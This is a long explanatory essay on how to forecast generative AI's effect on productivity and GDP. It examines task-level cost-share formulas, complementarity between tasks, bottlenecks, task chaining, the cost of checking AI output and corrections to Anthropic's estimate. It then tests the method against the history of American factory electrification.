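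The result varies from 18.3 to 45.9 percent in Lennox and Dixon's sensitivity tests. It depends most on how unevenly AI's benefits are spread across tasks. GDP rises much more if AI is extraordinarily good at some tasks than if it is moderately good at many, and they note there is little evidence on which is closer to the truth.

The estimates compare an economy without generative AI to one that has fully adapted to it. The model includes what firms pay for AI services and equipment, but not the cost or difficulty of the transition, even though about two thirds of all current work is reassigned or done in a new way. It also leaves out legal limits on AI use. It assumes that investors will supply as much capital as firms want without demanding a higher return, and this assumption makes the 19.7-point estimate less certain than the 10.1-point one.

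### When the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes, but *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) shows that it is only a first approximation for large ones. The formula uses a task's share of total costs from before the change, and that share changes when the task gets much cheaper. The formula remains exact only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where every task keeps the same share of costs whatever happens to its productivity.

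The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. As letters get cheaper, an insurer still needs someone to inspect flooded kitchens, so inspections take up a growing share of its costs and further savings on letters matter less and less. When σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and the insurer can shift its work toward the tasks that have become cheaper.

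Suppose that an economy has two tasks, each accounting for half of its costs, and that workers can move freely between them. If AI makes one task k times as productive, total output is multiplied by:

[½k^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of k.

| Change in one task | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 (fixed cost shares) | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more productive | Output +4.8% | Output +4.9% | Output +5.0% |
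| 10 times as productive | Output × 2.3 | Output × 3.2 | Output × 5.5 |
| Infinitely productive | Output × 4 | No limit | No limit |

σ barely matters for a 10 percent improvement, but for a tenfold improvement, output is more than twice as high with substitutes as with complements. The bottom row illustrates a point about what Jones and Tonetti (2026) call "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If tasks are complements, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some of them.

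Most of the evidence suggests that different kinds of work and different industries are complements. Baqaee and Farhi point out that the sales of Walmart and of US electricity producers are about equal as a share of GDP, so the theorem implies that losing a given fraction of either would do equal damage. They calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61 percent, while the simple formula gives 0.23 percent. Complementarity makes losses larger, but it also makes gains smaller. In the US, industries with slow productivity growth made up a rising share of the economy between 1948 and 2014, which lowered total TFP growth by 20 percentage points.

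Firms within an industry, by contrast, are mostly substitutes for one another. If one insurer uses AI far better than its rivals, customers can move to it, and its gain then raises GDP by more than its original size would suggest.

None of this makes much difference to Acemoglu's estimate, because he applies a moderate saving to less than 5 percent of the economy. Changing σ from 0.5 to 2 would move his result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks his 0.66 percent is far too low has to dispute his inputs or what he leaves out. The theorem is a serious problem for forecasters who expect AI to make a large part of all work many times cheaper.

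Even then, the exact value of σ may matter less than other assumptions. In the Australian model, raising the elasticities from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the GDP gain by only 2.6 points. But Lennox and Dixon treat tasks as complements throughout, so they do not test what happens if reorganization makes tasks easier to substitute, for example by letting an insurer replace inspections with photographs.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

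Like the exposure scores, the formula assumes that work stays organized as it is now, which makes the result too low in the long run. Suppose the claims office starts paying half of its claims automatically, with no human work, and uses AI as before on the rest. The average claim then takes 3.5 hours of work instead of 10, a saving of 65 percent, compared with 30 percent in the task-by-task calculation.

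New products have the same effect. An insurer that can settle claims for almost nothing might sell cover for a single bicycle ride, which nobody offers today because the paperwork would cost more than the premium. The formula leaves out products that do not exist yet. It also leaves out AI's contribution to research, which could keep raising growth for a long time, so Aghion and Bunel suggest that their estimate may be a lower bound.

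Other omissions make the forecasts too high. The most important in the near term is complementary investment. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* warns that businesses will need to invest significantly before any large-scale transformation. In GDP figures, this spending can hide a lack of progress, because building a data center adds to GDP immediately, whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using it.

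Aghion and Bunel add that weak competition could reduce the gains, since a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. The formula also assumes that the time AI saves goes into equally valuable work. If displaced workers stay unemployed, or a claims handler with a free afternoon has nothing useful to do, output rises by less than the formula predicts.

Critics often object that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new processes and products, but he has a reasonable answer for a ten-year forecast. Firms have to pay for reorganization before they benefit from it, so leaving out both the costs and the benefits may not make the estimate much too low. He also doubts that anyone can yet identify the new work AI will create. "What are the apps that are really going to change how we do things?" he asked in the MIT article.

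His inputs are more outdated than this argument. His labor-saving figure comes from experiments on AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and his profitability figure assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Correcting those inputs could raise his estimate several times over, even without counting any reorganization.

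## Checking whether task savings add up within a job or process

A forecaster who adds up task savings assumes that an hour saved on one task is as useful as an hour saved on any other. This is true if people can spend the saved time on whatever the work needs next. Often they can't, and the gain then depends on how the tasks fit together.

### The formula for tasks that depend on each other

Suppose that AI makes some tasks faster, while people keep spending the same number of hours on each task as before. A standard formula for the effect on output is:

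output multiple = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is a task's share of working time and x is how many times faster the task has become (1 if AI doesn't help). As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1, output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its original level. A simple average of the speeds would give 5.5 times. The formula for the whole economy gave 2.3 times for the same σ and speed-up, because in that formula workers can move to the slower tasks.

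| σ | How the tasks combine | Half the work 10 times faster | Claims office (60% of the work twice as fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | One task can fully replace another | Output × 5.5 | Output × 1.60 |
| 1 | Tasks partly make up for each other | Output × 3.2 | Output × 1.52 |
| 0.5 | Tasks are complements | Output × 1.8 | Output × 1.43 |
| 0 | The slowest task sets output | No change | No change |

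The row for σ = 0.5 also matches the ordinary case of one person who does every task on every file and starts the next file as soon as the last one is finished. In the claims office, AI cuts the work on a file from 10 hours to 7, so that person finishes 10/7, or 1.43, times as many files. σ = 0.5 is therefore less pessimistic than it may sound, because all the saved time goes into more files.

### The full sign-off desk

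Suppose the claims office handles 20 files a week with 200 staff hours. Every file has to go through a single sign-off desk, and sign-off takes 1.5 hours per file. The 20 files therefore already fill the 30 hours the desk has available each week.

AI halves the time spent on data entry, reading documents and drafting letters, which frees 60 hours a week. The office still completes only 20 files, because that is the most the desk can sign off. Files now wait longer at the desk because they reach it sooner.

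The manager then lets the simplest 70 percent of files skip the desk and trains the staff to do each other's tasks. Files that skip the desk take 5.5 hours each and the others take 7, for an average of 5.95. The same 200 hours are now enough for about 34 files, if there are that many to settle.

Under the new rule without AI, the average file would take 8.95 hours and the office would handle 22 files, only 2 more than with neither change. AI alone adds no files, but AI and the new rule together add 14. There is no natural way to divide those 14 files between the two.

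A smaller change would keep the rule that every file needs a signature but let the freed staff help with sign-off. The office could then handle 200/7, or about 29, files. This is the table's result for σ = 0.5, so even that forecast implicitly assumes that other staff help with sign-off.

The office could also cut the freed hours. It would then settle the same 20 files in 140 hours, so its labor productivity would rise by 43 percent while its output stayed the same. GDP would rise by about as much as the cost-saving formula predicts only if the people who left found equally productive work elsewhere.

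Even cutting hours takes some reorganization. The office has five full-time employees, and if the savings are spread evenly, each has 12 free hours a week. Everyone still has work to do, so the manager has to regroup the tasks into three and a half full-time jobs before laying anyone off.

### When quality multiplies

A task done badly can also spoil the rest of the work, even if it is done quickly. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 by multiplying the quality of all the tasks together. He called this the O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten tasks and a worker does each at 95 percent of full quality, the result is worth only about 60 percent of a perfect one. At 99 percent, it is worth about 90 percent. Small improvements on every task can therefore make a large difference to output.

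The same logic can apply between workers. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a firm's output as its workers' individual outputs multiplied together, so making one worker more productive is worth more when their colleagues are good. Two insurers could save the same number of minutes with the same letter-drafting AI and gain quite different amounts.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to AI. Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explain their model step by step. A worker divides h hours evenly among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Call this quality q, so that output is q^n. AI then takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides the same h hours among the tasks that remain. Each of those gets n/(n−k) times as much time as before,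 so output becomes:

θ^k × (q × n/(n−k))^(n−k)

Output is certain to rise if the AI is at least as good as the worker was. It can also rise if the AI is somewhat worse, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Rearranging the formula shows that output rises whenever θ/q is greater than ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k). The AI's quality must exceed half the worker's former quality if it takes over three of six tasks, and about 70 percent if it takes over five.

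These numbers shouldn't be taken literally. If AI matched the worker's quality on three of six tasks, the worker would have twice as long for each of the other three, and the formula would make output eight times as large. A claims office wouldn't become that much more productive by giving its inspectors longer in each kitchen, because at some point extra time stops improving the work. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and adding up task savings leaves the effect out.

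Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures will overstate job losses when tasks are complements, and that a worker's income can rise when AI takes over part of the job. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the value of automating another.

Imas and his co-author add that the number of tasks workers still do affects a firm's incentive to automate. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. A firm has much more reason to pay if its workers do only that task than if they also do 19 others, because automating it saves their whole wages only if they do nothing else. Imas and his co-author therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but do many more kinds of tasks.

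There is some evidence that workers do shift their time in this way. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés to identify what US firms used AI for between 2010 and 2023, and compared these uses with the tasks in each occupation. They measured the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them. For example, a customer service chatbot affects most of a worker's tasks a little, while software that files expense reports affects one task a lot.

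Over five years, an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. Two jobs with the same average exposure can therefore have rather different prospects. Schmidt and colleagues also found this in their much longer record of patents.

Firms do not adopt AI at random, so Hampole and colleagues looked for a cause of adoption that had little to do with a firm's own prospects. They used the universities each firm had historically hired from. When those universities began to produce more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply. Firms that adopted AI for this reason grew faster and hired more people, which offset most of the job losses in exposed occupations.

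This is good evidence against reading average exposure as a forecast of job losses. It is weaker evidence about output, since the main results concern employment, and almost all the data predate generative AI. The method also misses firms that bought AI instead of developing it themselves.

### Handing AI several steps at once

Most exposure scores rate each task separately, but firms can give AI several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that does this and has a person check only the final result. The paper calls this block of steps an AI chain.

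Suppose that a person spends t hours instructing the AI and checking its output, and tries again whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time for the whole chain is:

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain doesn't add any checking, but it makes failure more likely.

In the claims office, data entry, reading documents and drafting letters are consecutive steps that together take 6 hours per file by hand. Suppose each attempt with AI takes 54 minutes of a person's time, whether the AI does one step or all three.

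| AI's success rate on each step | Hours if a person checks every step | Hours if a person checks only the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

At a 90 percent success rate, checking every step takes the 3 hours assumed so far for the claims office, and the chain takes less than half as long. At 50 percent, the chain is slower than doing everything by hand. The chain is the better way to use AI once the success rate passes about 58 percent.

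The middle row shows how exposure scores can be too low. Taken separately, each step would take 77 minutes with AI instead of two hours. That 36 percent saving is below the 50 percent that Eloundou and colleagues require, so a careful rater would score all three tasks as not exposed, even though AI saves 56 percent of the time across the whole chain.

The time saved also depends on where in the job the steps suited to AI fall. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. AI can do the background research, find examples and draft the slides for a lecturer, who then checks the finished slides. A tutor needs similar help, but in small pieces, between questions to the student. The two jobs could have the same exposure score, but AI would save the lecturer more time.

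Firms in this model can also redraw jobs. Passing work from one person to another takes time, so a firm may merge two jobs even though it has to pay for someone with both sets of skills. As AI improves, little may change for a while, until a longer chain or a different set of jobs suddenly becomes the cheapest option. A forecaster who extrapolates from the early gains would underestimate the later ones.

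To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 exposure scores with records of Claude use, and had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in the order people would do them. The steps people did with AI tended to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were more scattered.

But neighboring steps are often similar, so AI might be good at both whether or not anyone chains them. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by comparing similar steps in different occupations, and find that people are more likely to use AI for a step when its neighbors are also done with AI. They still relied on a language model to guess the order of steps in a typical workplace, and did not observe the firms themselves.

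More recent data suggest that people are handing over longer stretches of work. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that producing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but one human prompt in Claude Code, the company's tool for long tasks that AI carries out by itself.

### The cost of checking

The chain model assumes that checking the last step takes the same time however many steps came before it, which is doubtful for many kinds of work. Anyone can read a claims letter in a few minutes, but to know whether it is correct, they may have to open the medical report the AI summarized.

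Checking can even turn a time saving into a loss. Suppose the signer in the claims office trusts AI-drafted letters less and spends 2 hours on each file instead of 1.5. The signer then gets through 15 files a week instead of 20, so the office settles a quarter fewer claims even though the drafters work faster.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think checking AI's work will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing. They argue that the cost of checking also explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where they can judge the output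 in seconds.

This is a theory, and the limit may be less strict than Catalini and colleagues suggest. Firms already leave some human work unchecked. An insurer might review one in twenty small payments and accept a few mistakes, and ordinary software can reject any payment above the policy limit. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will often find it profitable to skip checks, but they expect hidden errors to accumulate. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors. Checking will probably limit output more when mistakes are expensive, so the limit could be much tighter for hospital bills than for bicycle claims.

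A forecaster needs to know whether the time savings include checking. Anthropic's original estimate leaves out any work people do after the chat ends, including checking and correcting the output. Its average saving of about 80 percent is larger than the savings in most controlled trials. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to this omission and partly to the older models used in those trials.

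### Anthropic's estimate after two corrections

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) recalculated Anthropic's estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. It used a million conversations from the Claude chat app and a million records from the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access Claude. Without corrections, both sources again gave 1.8 points.

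They then allowed for failed tasks by multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that task, as judged by Claude itself. On the API, the success rate fell from around 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more.

Finally, they allowed for bottleneck tasks by applying the complementarity formula within each occupation, with σ = 0.5.

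| Added to annual labor productivity growth over ten years | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections (σ = 1) | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Failed tasks only | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck tasks only (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failed tasks and bottleneck tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks are substitutes (σ = 1.5), no failures | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Once the estimates are corrected for bottlenecks, correcting for failures changes them little. When slow tasks limit output, output is about the same whether AI makes the other tasks five or ten times faster. The API results depend more on σ because API use is concentrated in fewer tasks.

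Appel and colleagues did not estimate σ, and they present 0.5 as one possible value, but there is a good reason to prefer it to the original value of 1. As the claims office example shows, σ = 0.5 corresponds to one person who does each task in turn and uses every saved hour. With σ = 1, a tenfold speed-up on half of a job raises output 3.2 times, even though the other half takes as long as before. That is possible only if the job changes, for example if a programmer writes far more code and goes to fewer meetings for each piece of it. For jobs that stay as they are, 0.6 to 0.8 points is a better estimate from the same data than 1.8.

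The true figure could be even lower. The correction covers bottlenecks within an occupation but not between occupations, so it would miss the delay when a claims handler's files wait for a manager's signature. It also assumes that a failed attempt saves no time, but a failure can waste time. If AI cuts an hour's task to 12 minutes but works only 60 percent of the time, the correction gives an average saving of 29 minutes. The saving drops to 24 minutes if the worker loses those 12 minutes on each failure and then does the task by hand.

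Another error could go the other way, and it may be larger than all of these. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in their million conversations, and assumed that AI saves no time on the rest. They chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8. If they had included every task with at least 15 conversations, the uncorrected estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Few people might bring a task to Claude because AI is rarely useful for it, or because few have tried it yet, and we can't tell which from the data.

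All of these figures are based on how people used Claude in November 2025, with the gains spread over ten years. Models have improved since then, which should raise success rates and the number of tasks people use AI for. The corrections are more useful as a guide to method than as current estimates. Two reasonable adjustments removed more than half of the estimated gain, and a forecaster who starts from a larger number should expect them to matter at least as much.

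### Tasks or systems?

The economist Timothy Bresnahan makes a stronger claim about why task savings do not add up, as do Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They argue that the value of AI comes mainly from redesigning systems, and that replacing a person with a machine in one task of an old system is worth much less. On this view, an insurer should ask how it would settle claims if it were starting today, and whether a small claim needs a letter at all, rather than whether AI can draft the letter.

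The claims office gives this argument some support, since AI added nothing there until the manager changed the rule. But the redesign was worth little without AI, and its value depended on the size of the task savings. If AI had saved 1 hour per file instead of 3, the redesigned office would have handled about 25 files a week instead of 34. A forecaster would therefore have to account for both the task savings and the new rule.

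The evidence is mixed too. Anthropic cites a randomized trial in which AI did not save time on complete software features, despite large estimated savings on the separate tasks, as we would expect on the systems view. But the firms that Hampole and colleagues studied became more productive after adopting AI, and workers in exposed jobs seem to have gained simply by moving their time to other tasks. It isn't clear how much these firms also redesigned their work. The chain model cannot settle the question either, because Demirer and colleagues hold the list of steps fixed. Firms in the model can regroup and reassign steps but cannot discover that a step is unnecessary.

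*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that estimates of how AI exposure affects workers can be biased in either direction if they leave out job redesign. Suppose that AI begins to read medical images. A hospital might split the radiologist's old job between a clinician who advises other doctors and a specialist who monitors the AI, or it might combine the two roles into one broad job. A study that compares more and less exposed workers would attribute some of the effect of this choice to exposure, and the error could be positive or negative depending on what the hospital did. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to observe how firms redrew the jobs.

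In his *LAIbor Economics* lecture slides, the MIT economist David Autor (2026) still lists as an open question whether it is enough to think of AI as automating tasks or whether a richer notion of jobs is needed.

Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that task-level analysis "remains the right place to start", but he objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed items. After looking at an exposure score, he would ask whether the exposed tasks are bottlenecks, whether workers can use the freed time to do their other tasks better, whether firms will redesign the job, and whether demand will grow if the service gets cheaper.

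This seems right, because nobody can redesign a claims office around AI without knowing which steps AI can do. Even Demirer and colleagues needed the 2023 exposure scores to test their model of chains. The systems view is also hard to forecast from, because it includes no estimate of how large the gain from a redesign will be or how long it will take. If no gain appears, supporters of the view can always reply that firms haven't redesigned enough yet. Estimating the gain's size and timing requires evidence from technologies that firms have already reorganized around.

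## Testing the method on factory electrification

Between about 1880 and 1930, American manufacturers switched from steam engines and water wheels to electric motors. Forecasters who expect AI's gains to arrive slowly often cite this episode, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David wrote that people in 1900 might well have said they saw electric generators "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He was comparing electricity with computers, and he warned that the analogy has many limits if taken too literally.

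Electrification is a useful test of the forecasting method because we know how it turned out and engineers at the time recorded what power cost. A forecaster in the 1890s could have done the same arithmetic for motors that economists now do for AI.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories distributed power before and after electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those to the machines.

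The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that order suited the work poorly. All the shafting turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Fire could spread between floors through the ceiling holes made for the belts.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Most early buyers put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, so electricity gave owners more choice about where to build, but the work inside the building went on as before. A claims office makes a similar change when it has AI draft the same letters for the same manager to sign.

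In the 1890s, some owners adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. With group drive, the shafts could point in any direction, and an owner could put machines for related operations together in one shop. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

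Group drive also let owners run one shop at night without turning the shafts in the others. A broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. Many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance because their walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts.

Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and move a machine without disturbing the others. Cranes could travel overhead in any part of the plant. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer carried heavy shafting, and some new buildings had skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. David and Wright add that unit drive made single-story factories practical.

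Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. An owner who looked only at the cost of power had little reason to choose unit drive.

### The forecast from the 1890s

Suppose that an adviser in the 1890s had estimated the gain from electrification by multiplying the expected saving by its share of costs. According to the engineers Devine cites, fuel usually made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of producing a unit of output, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. The forecast would have been:

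- Lowest: 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.1 percent of costs
- Highest: 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent of costs

More optimistic assumptions would not have raised the estimate much. One engineer recalled that his company had promised some customers savings of up to 60 percent on coal. With fuel at 3 percent of total costs, that would have saved at most 1.8 percent of the total. The full cost of driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, was less than a tenth of total costs and probably closer to a twentieth, so even if electricity had driven every machine for free, the factory would have saved less than 10 percent.

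Manufacturers reported much larger gains. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized their experience for a meeting of engineers. He said factories often produced 20 to 30 percent more, and sometimes more than that, without adding workers, machines or space.

An increase in output can't be compared directly with a cost saving, because a factory that makes more goods also uses more materials. If materials are half of all costs and the factory spreads the other half over 20 to 30 percent more goods, the cost of each unit falls by 8 to 12 percent.

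| What the adviser counts | Saving on goods that cost $1,000 to make |
|---|---|
| Typical coal saving | $1 to $7.50 |
| Largest coal saving promised | Up to $18 |
| Driving the machines becomes free | Under $100, probably about $50 |
| Output gains that Crocker reported | About $83 to $115 |

The last row may be unreliable for several reasons. Crocker had co-founded a motor manufacturer, Crocker-Wheeler, and several of Devine's other sources worked for companies that sold electrical equipment. Factories that had gained nothing were less likely to report their results to a meeting of engineers. Nobody compared the electrified factories with similar ones that had kept steam power.

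But some customers were just as enthusiastic. S. M. Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts, so he probably didn't buy the motors to save coal.

The adviser's forecast leaves out most of what the factories gained. If the adviser had scored factory tasks for their exposure to electric motors, turning the machines would have counted as exposed, but carrying materials between machines would have scored zero, because a motor attached to a lathe doesn't carry anything. Yet laborers had less carrying to do once factories arranged their machines in the right order.

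Handling materials was also a much bigger expense than coal. In 1934, the economist Harry Jerome estimated that it accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill (Damron 2025, *Gains from Factory Electrification*). He also found in surveys that many factories cut this cost by rearranging their machines so that materials no longer had to go back and forth.

The cost-share formula, Hulten's theorem, could have included a saving on handling, but only if the adviser had known in advance that factories would be rearranged and how much less carrying workers would then do. A list of existing tasks doesn't contain that information.

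This problem affects some new sources of power more than others. According to Devine, American factories that switched from water to steam did not redesign their buildings or rearrange their machines as they later did for electricity. They adopted steam mainly because it was cheaper or was available in places and seasons without water power. A forecast based on the cost of power would probably have been more accurate for steam than for electricity.

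### Evidence from North Carolina factories

Damron provides a better test of the engineers' reports. He collected the records that North Carolina manufacturers, including 714 cotton mills, sent to the state between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent over those years.

Damron followed individual mills over time and compared those that electrified with those that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 9 percent. He measured TFP as the part of a mill's output not explained by its horsepower or its number of workers and spindles.

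The mills that electrified installed more horsepower and spindles per worker, but this accounts for little of the gain. Damron also tested whether they ran more night shifts or made more valuable products from each pound of cotton, and found no clear evidence of either. He concludes that the mills must have arranged their machines more efficiently.

This is an inference, because the records do not show where the machines stood, but a comparison of fully and partly electrified mills gives it some support. Mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without electricity. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if old shafts and belts prevented owners from rearranging the work. But Damron is comparing different mills, so the fully electric ones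 may have had other advantages, such as newer buildings.

Owners also chose when to electrify, and better managers might have done so sooner. Following the same mill over time controls for any advantage it always had, but not for one it gained at the same time as the motors. Damron found no sign that more productive mills were more likely to electrify next, which makes this explanation less plausible.

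He also matched 1,140 factories in other industries between 1915 and 1920. Among these, electrification was associated with an increase of about 25 percent in output per worker. The estimate is imprecise, but it falls in the middle of Crocker's range.

The true gain for a typical factory was probably smaller than the engineers' reports suggest but much larger than the coal savings. If materials again make up half of costs, a 9 percent increase in TFP saves about $41 on goods that cost $1,000 to make. That is more than five times the highest typical coal saving, and almost as much as the mill would have saved if driving its machines had cost nothing. The adviser's estimate was therefore far too low, even if we ignore everything the motor sellers claimed.

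### David's explanation of the delay

Factories adopted electric drive slowly. The first column of figures below is Devine's estimate of electric drive's share of all capacity for driving machinery. The other two columns come from the productivity figures he uses for American manufacturing, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
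|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten years. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected almost all of manufacturing.

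Electrification is one of the two causes David and Wright propose. Unit drive could explain the recovery in output per unit of capital, since factories no longer paid for heavy shafting or the strong walls that supported it, and materials moved through their machines faster. They find that output per unit of capital improved more in industries that electrified more.

They attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner with a working steam engine and a building full of shafts would have lost money by scrapping them. Group drive was a compromise that let owners add motors to the equipment they already had. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new plants, which they designed around unit drive.

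Cheap electricity from utilities also came late. David and Wright date the large fall in electricity's real price to after 1914–1917. In 1909, 64 percent of factories' motor capacity still ran on power generated on site, but by 1919, 57 percent ran on power bought from utilities.

The machines had to change too. Toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. For decades, engineers disagreed about the best system. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric still thought the choice between group and unit drive depended on the details of the factory.

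Buying the motors also did not guarantee a gain. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and send engineers to install them properly, free of charge. It would not have needed to do this if every owner had known how to use a motor well.

### How much of the 1920s boom came from electricity?

Even David and Wright attribute only part of the jump in productivity after 1919 to reorganizing factories around electric motors. The other cause they give is a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. Compared with other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became more careful about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright believe that electrification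 and the new labor market reinforced each other.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, give electricity a smaller role. They recalculated TFP growth for 38 sectors of the US economy between 1899 and 1941, accounting better for the rising education of workers. They then tested David's claim that electricity produced large spillovers, meaning that the industries using it gained more productivity than they paid for.

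They did find spillovers in the 1920s, when TFP growth accelerated more in manufacturing industries where the use of electric motors grew faster. But TFP in the private economy grew 1.63 percent a year, and electricity contributed only 0.23 percentage points of that, or about 14 percent. About 0.07 points came from the electrical industries themselves and 0.16 from spillovers in manufacturing. In the 1930s, they found no significant spillovers from electric motors in manufacturing.

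Bakker and colleagues therefore reject electricity as the main source of growth. They give more credit to an educated workforce, industrial research, and competition that forced inefficient firms to close. Growth came from many sectors, including shops, railroads and farms.

Their 14 percent applies to the whole private economy, and manufacturing made up only about a quarter of that. Damron cites estimates that attribute between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in manufacturing alone during the 1920s to electrification.

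The 14 percent may also be too low. Bakker and colleagues measure spillovers by how much an industry's growth accelerated after 1919. If electric motors had already been raising an industry's productivity at a steady rate for 20 years, its growth would not have accelerated, and their method would miss some of the benefit. They advise caution about the spillover estimates because economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers.

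Even by the highest of these estimates, half of manufacturing's TFP growth had other causes. A forecaster who expects AI to repeat the productivity growth of the 1920s once firms have reorganized is therefore also assuming similar changes in wages, schooling and competition. The North Carolina records are a better guide to the effect of reorganization, because they allow a comparison between factories that electrified and others in the same years.

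### Faster gains near cheap power

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) find in *Powering Up Productivity* that factories with cheap electricity saw gains without a long delay. If the time needed to reorganize had caused the long delay in gains from electrification, these factories should have experienced it too.

In the early years of electrification, utilities could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, and hydropower plants produced it much more cheaply than most other plants. Fiszbein and colleagues compared large urban counties within 70 kilometers of a hydropower plant with counties farther away, using census data from 1890 to 1940. Within each county, they compared industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification, such as flour milling, with industries that had needed little. They tested whether the gap in productivity growth between those industries was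 larger near hydropower.

This design rules out some obvious alternative explanations. Better transport in counties near rivers would help all their industries, so it would not widen the gap. Improvements in flour milling everywhere would widen the gap in both kinds of county. Fiszbein and colleagues also checked the 1880 figures and found no sign that power-intensive industries were already doing better in the counties that later had hydropower.

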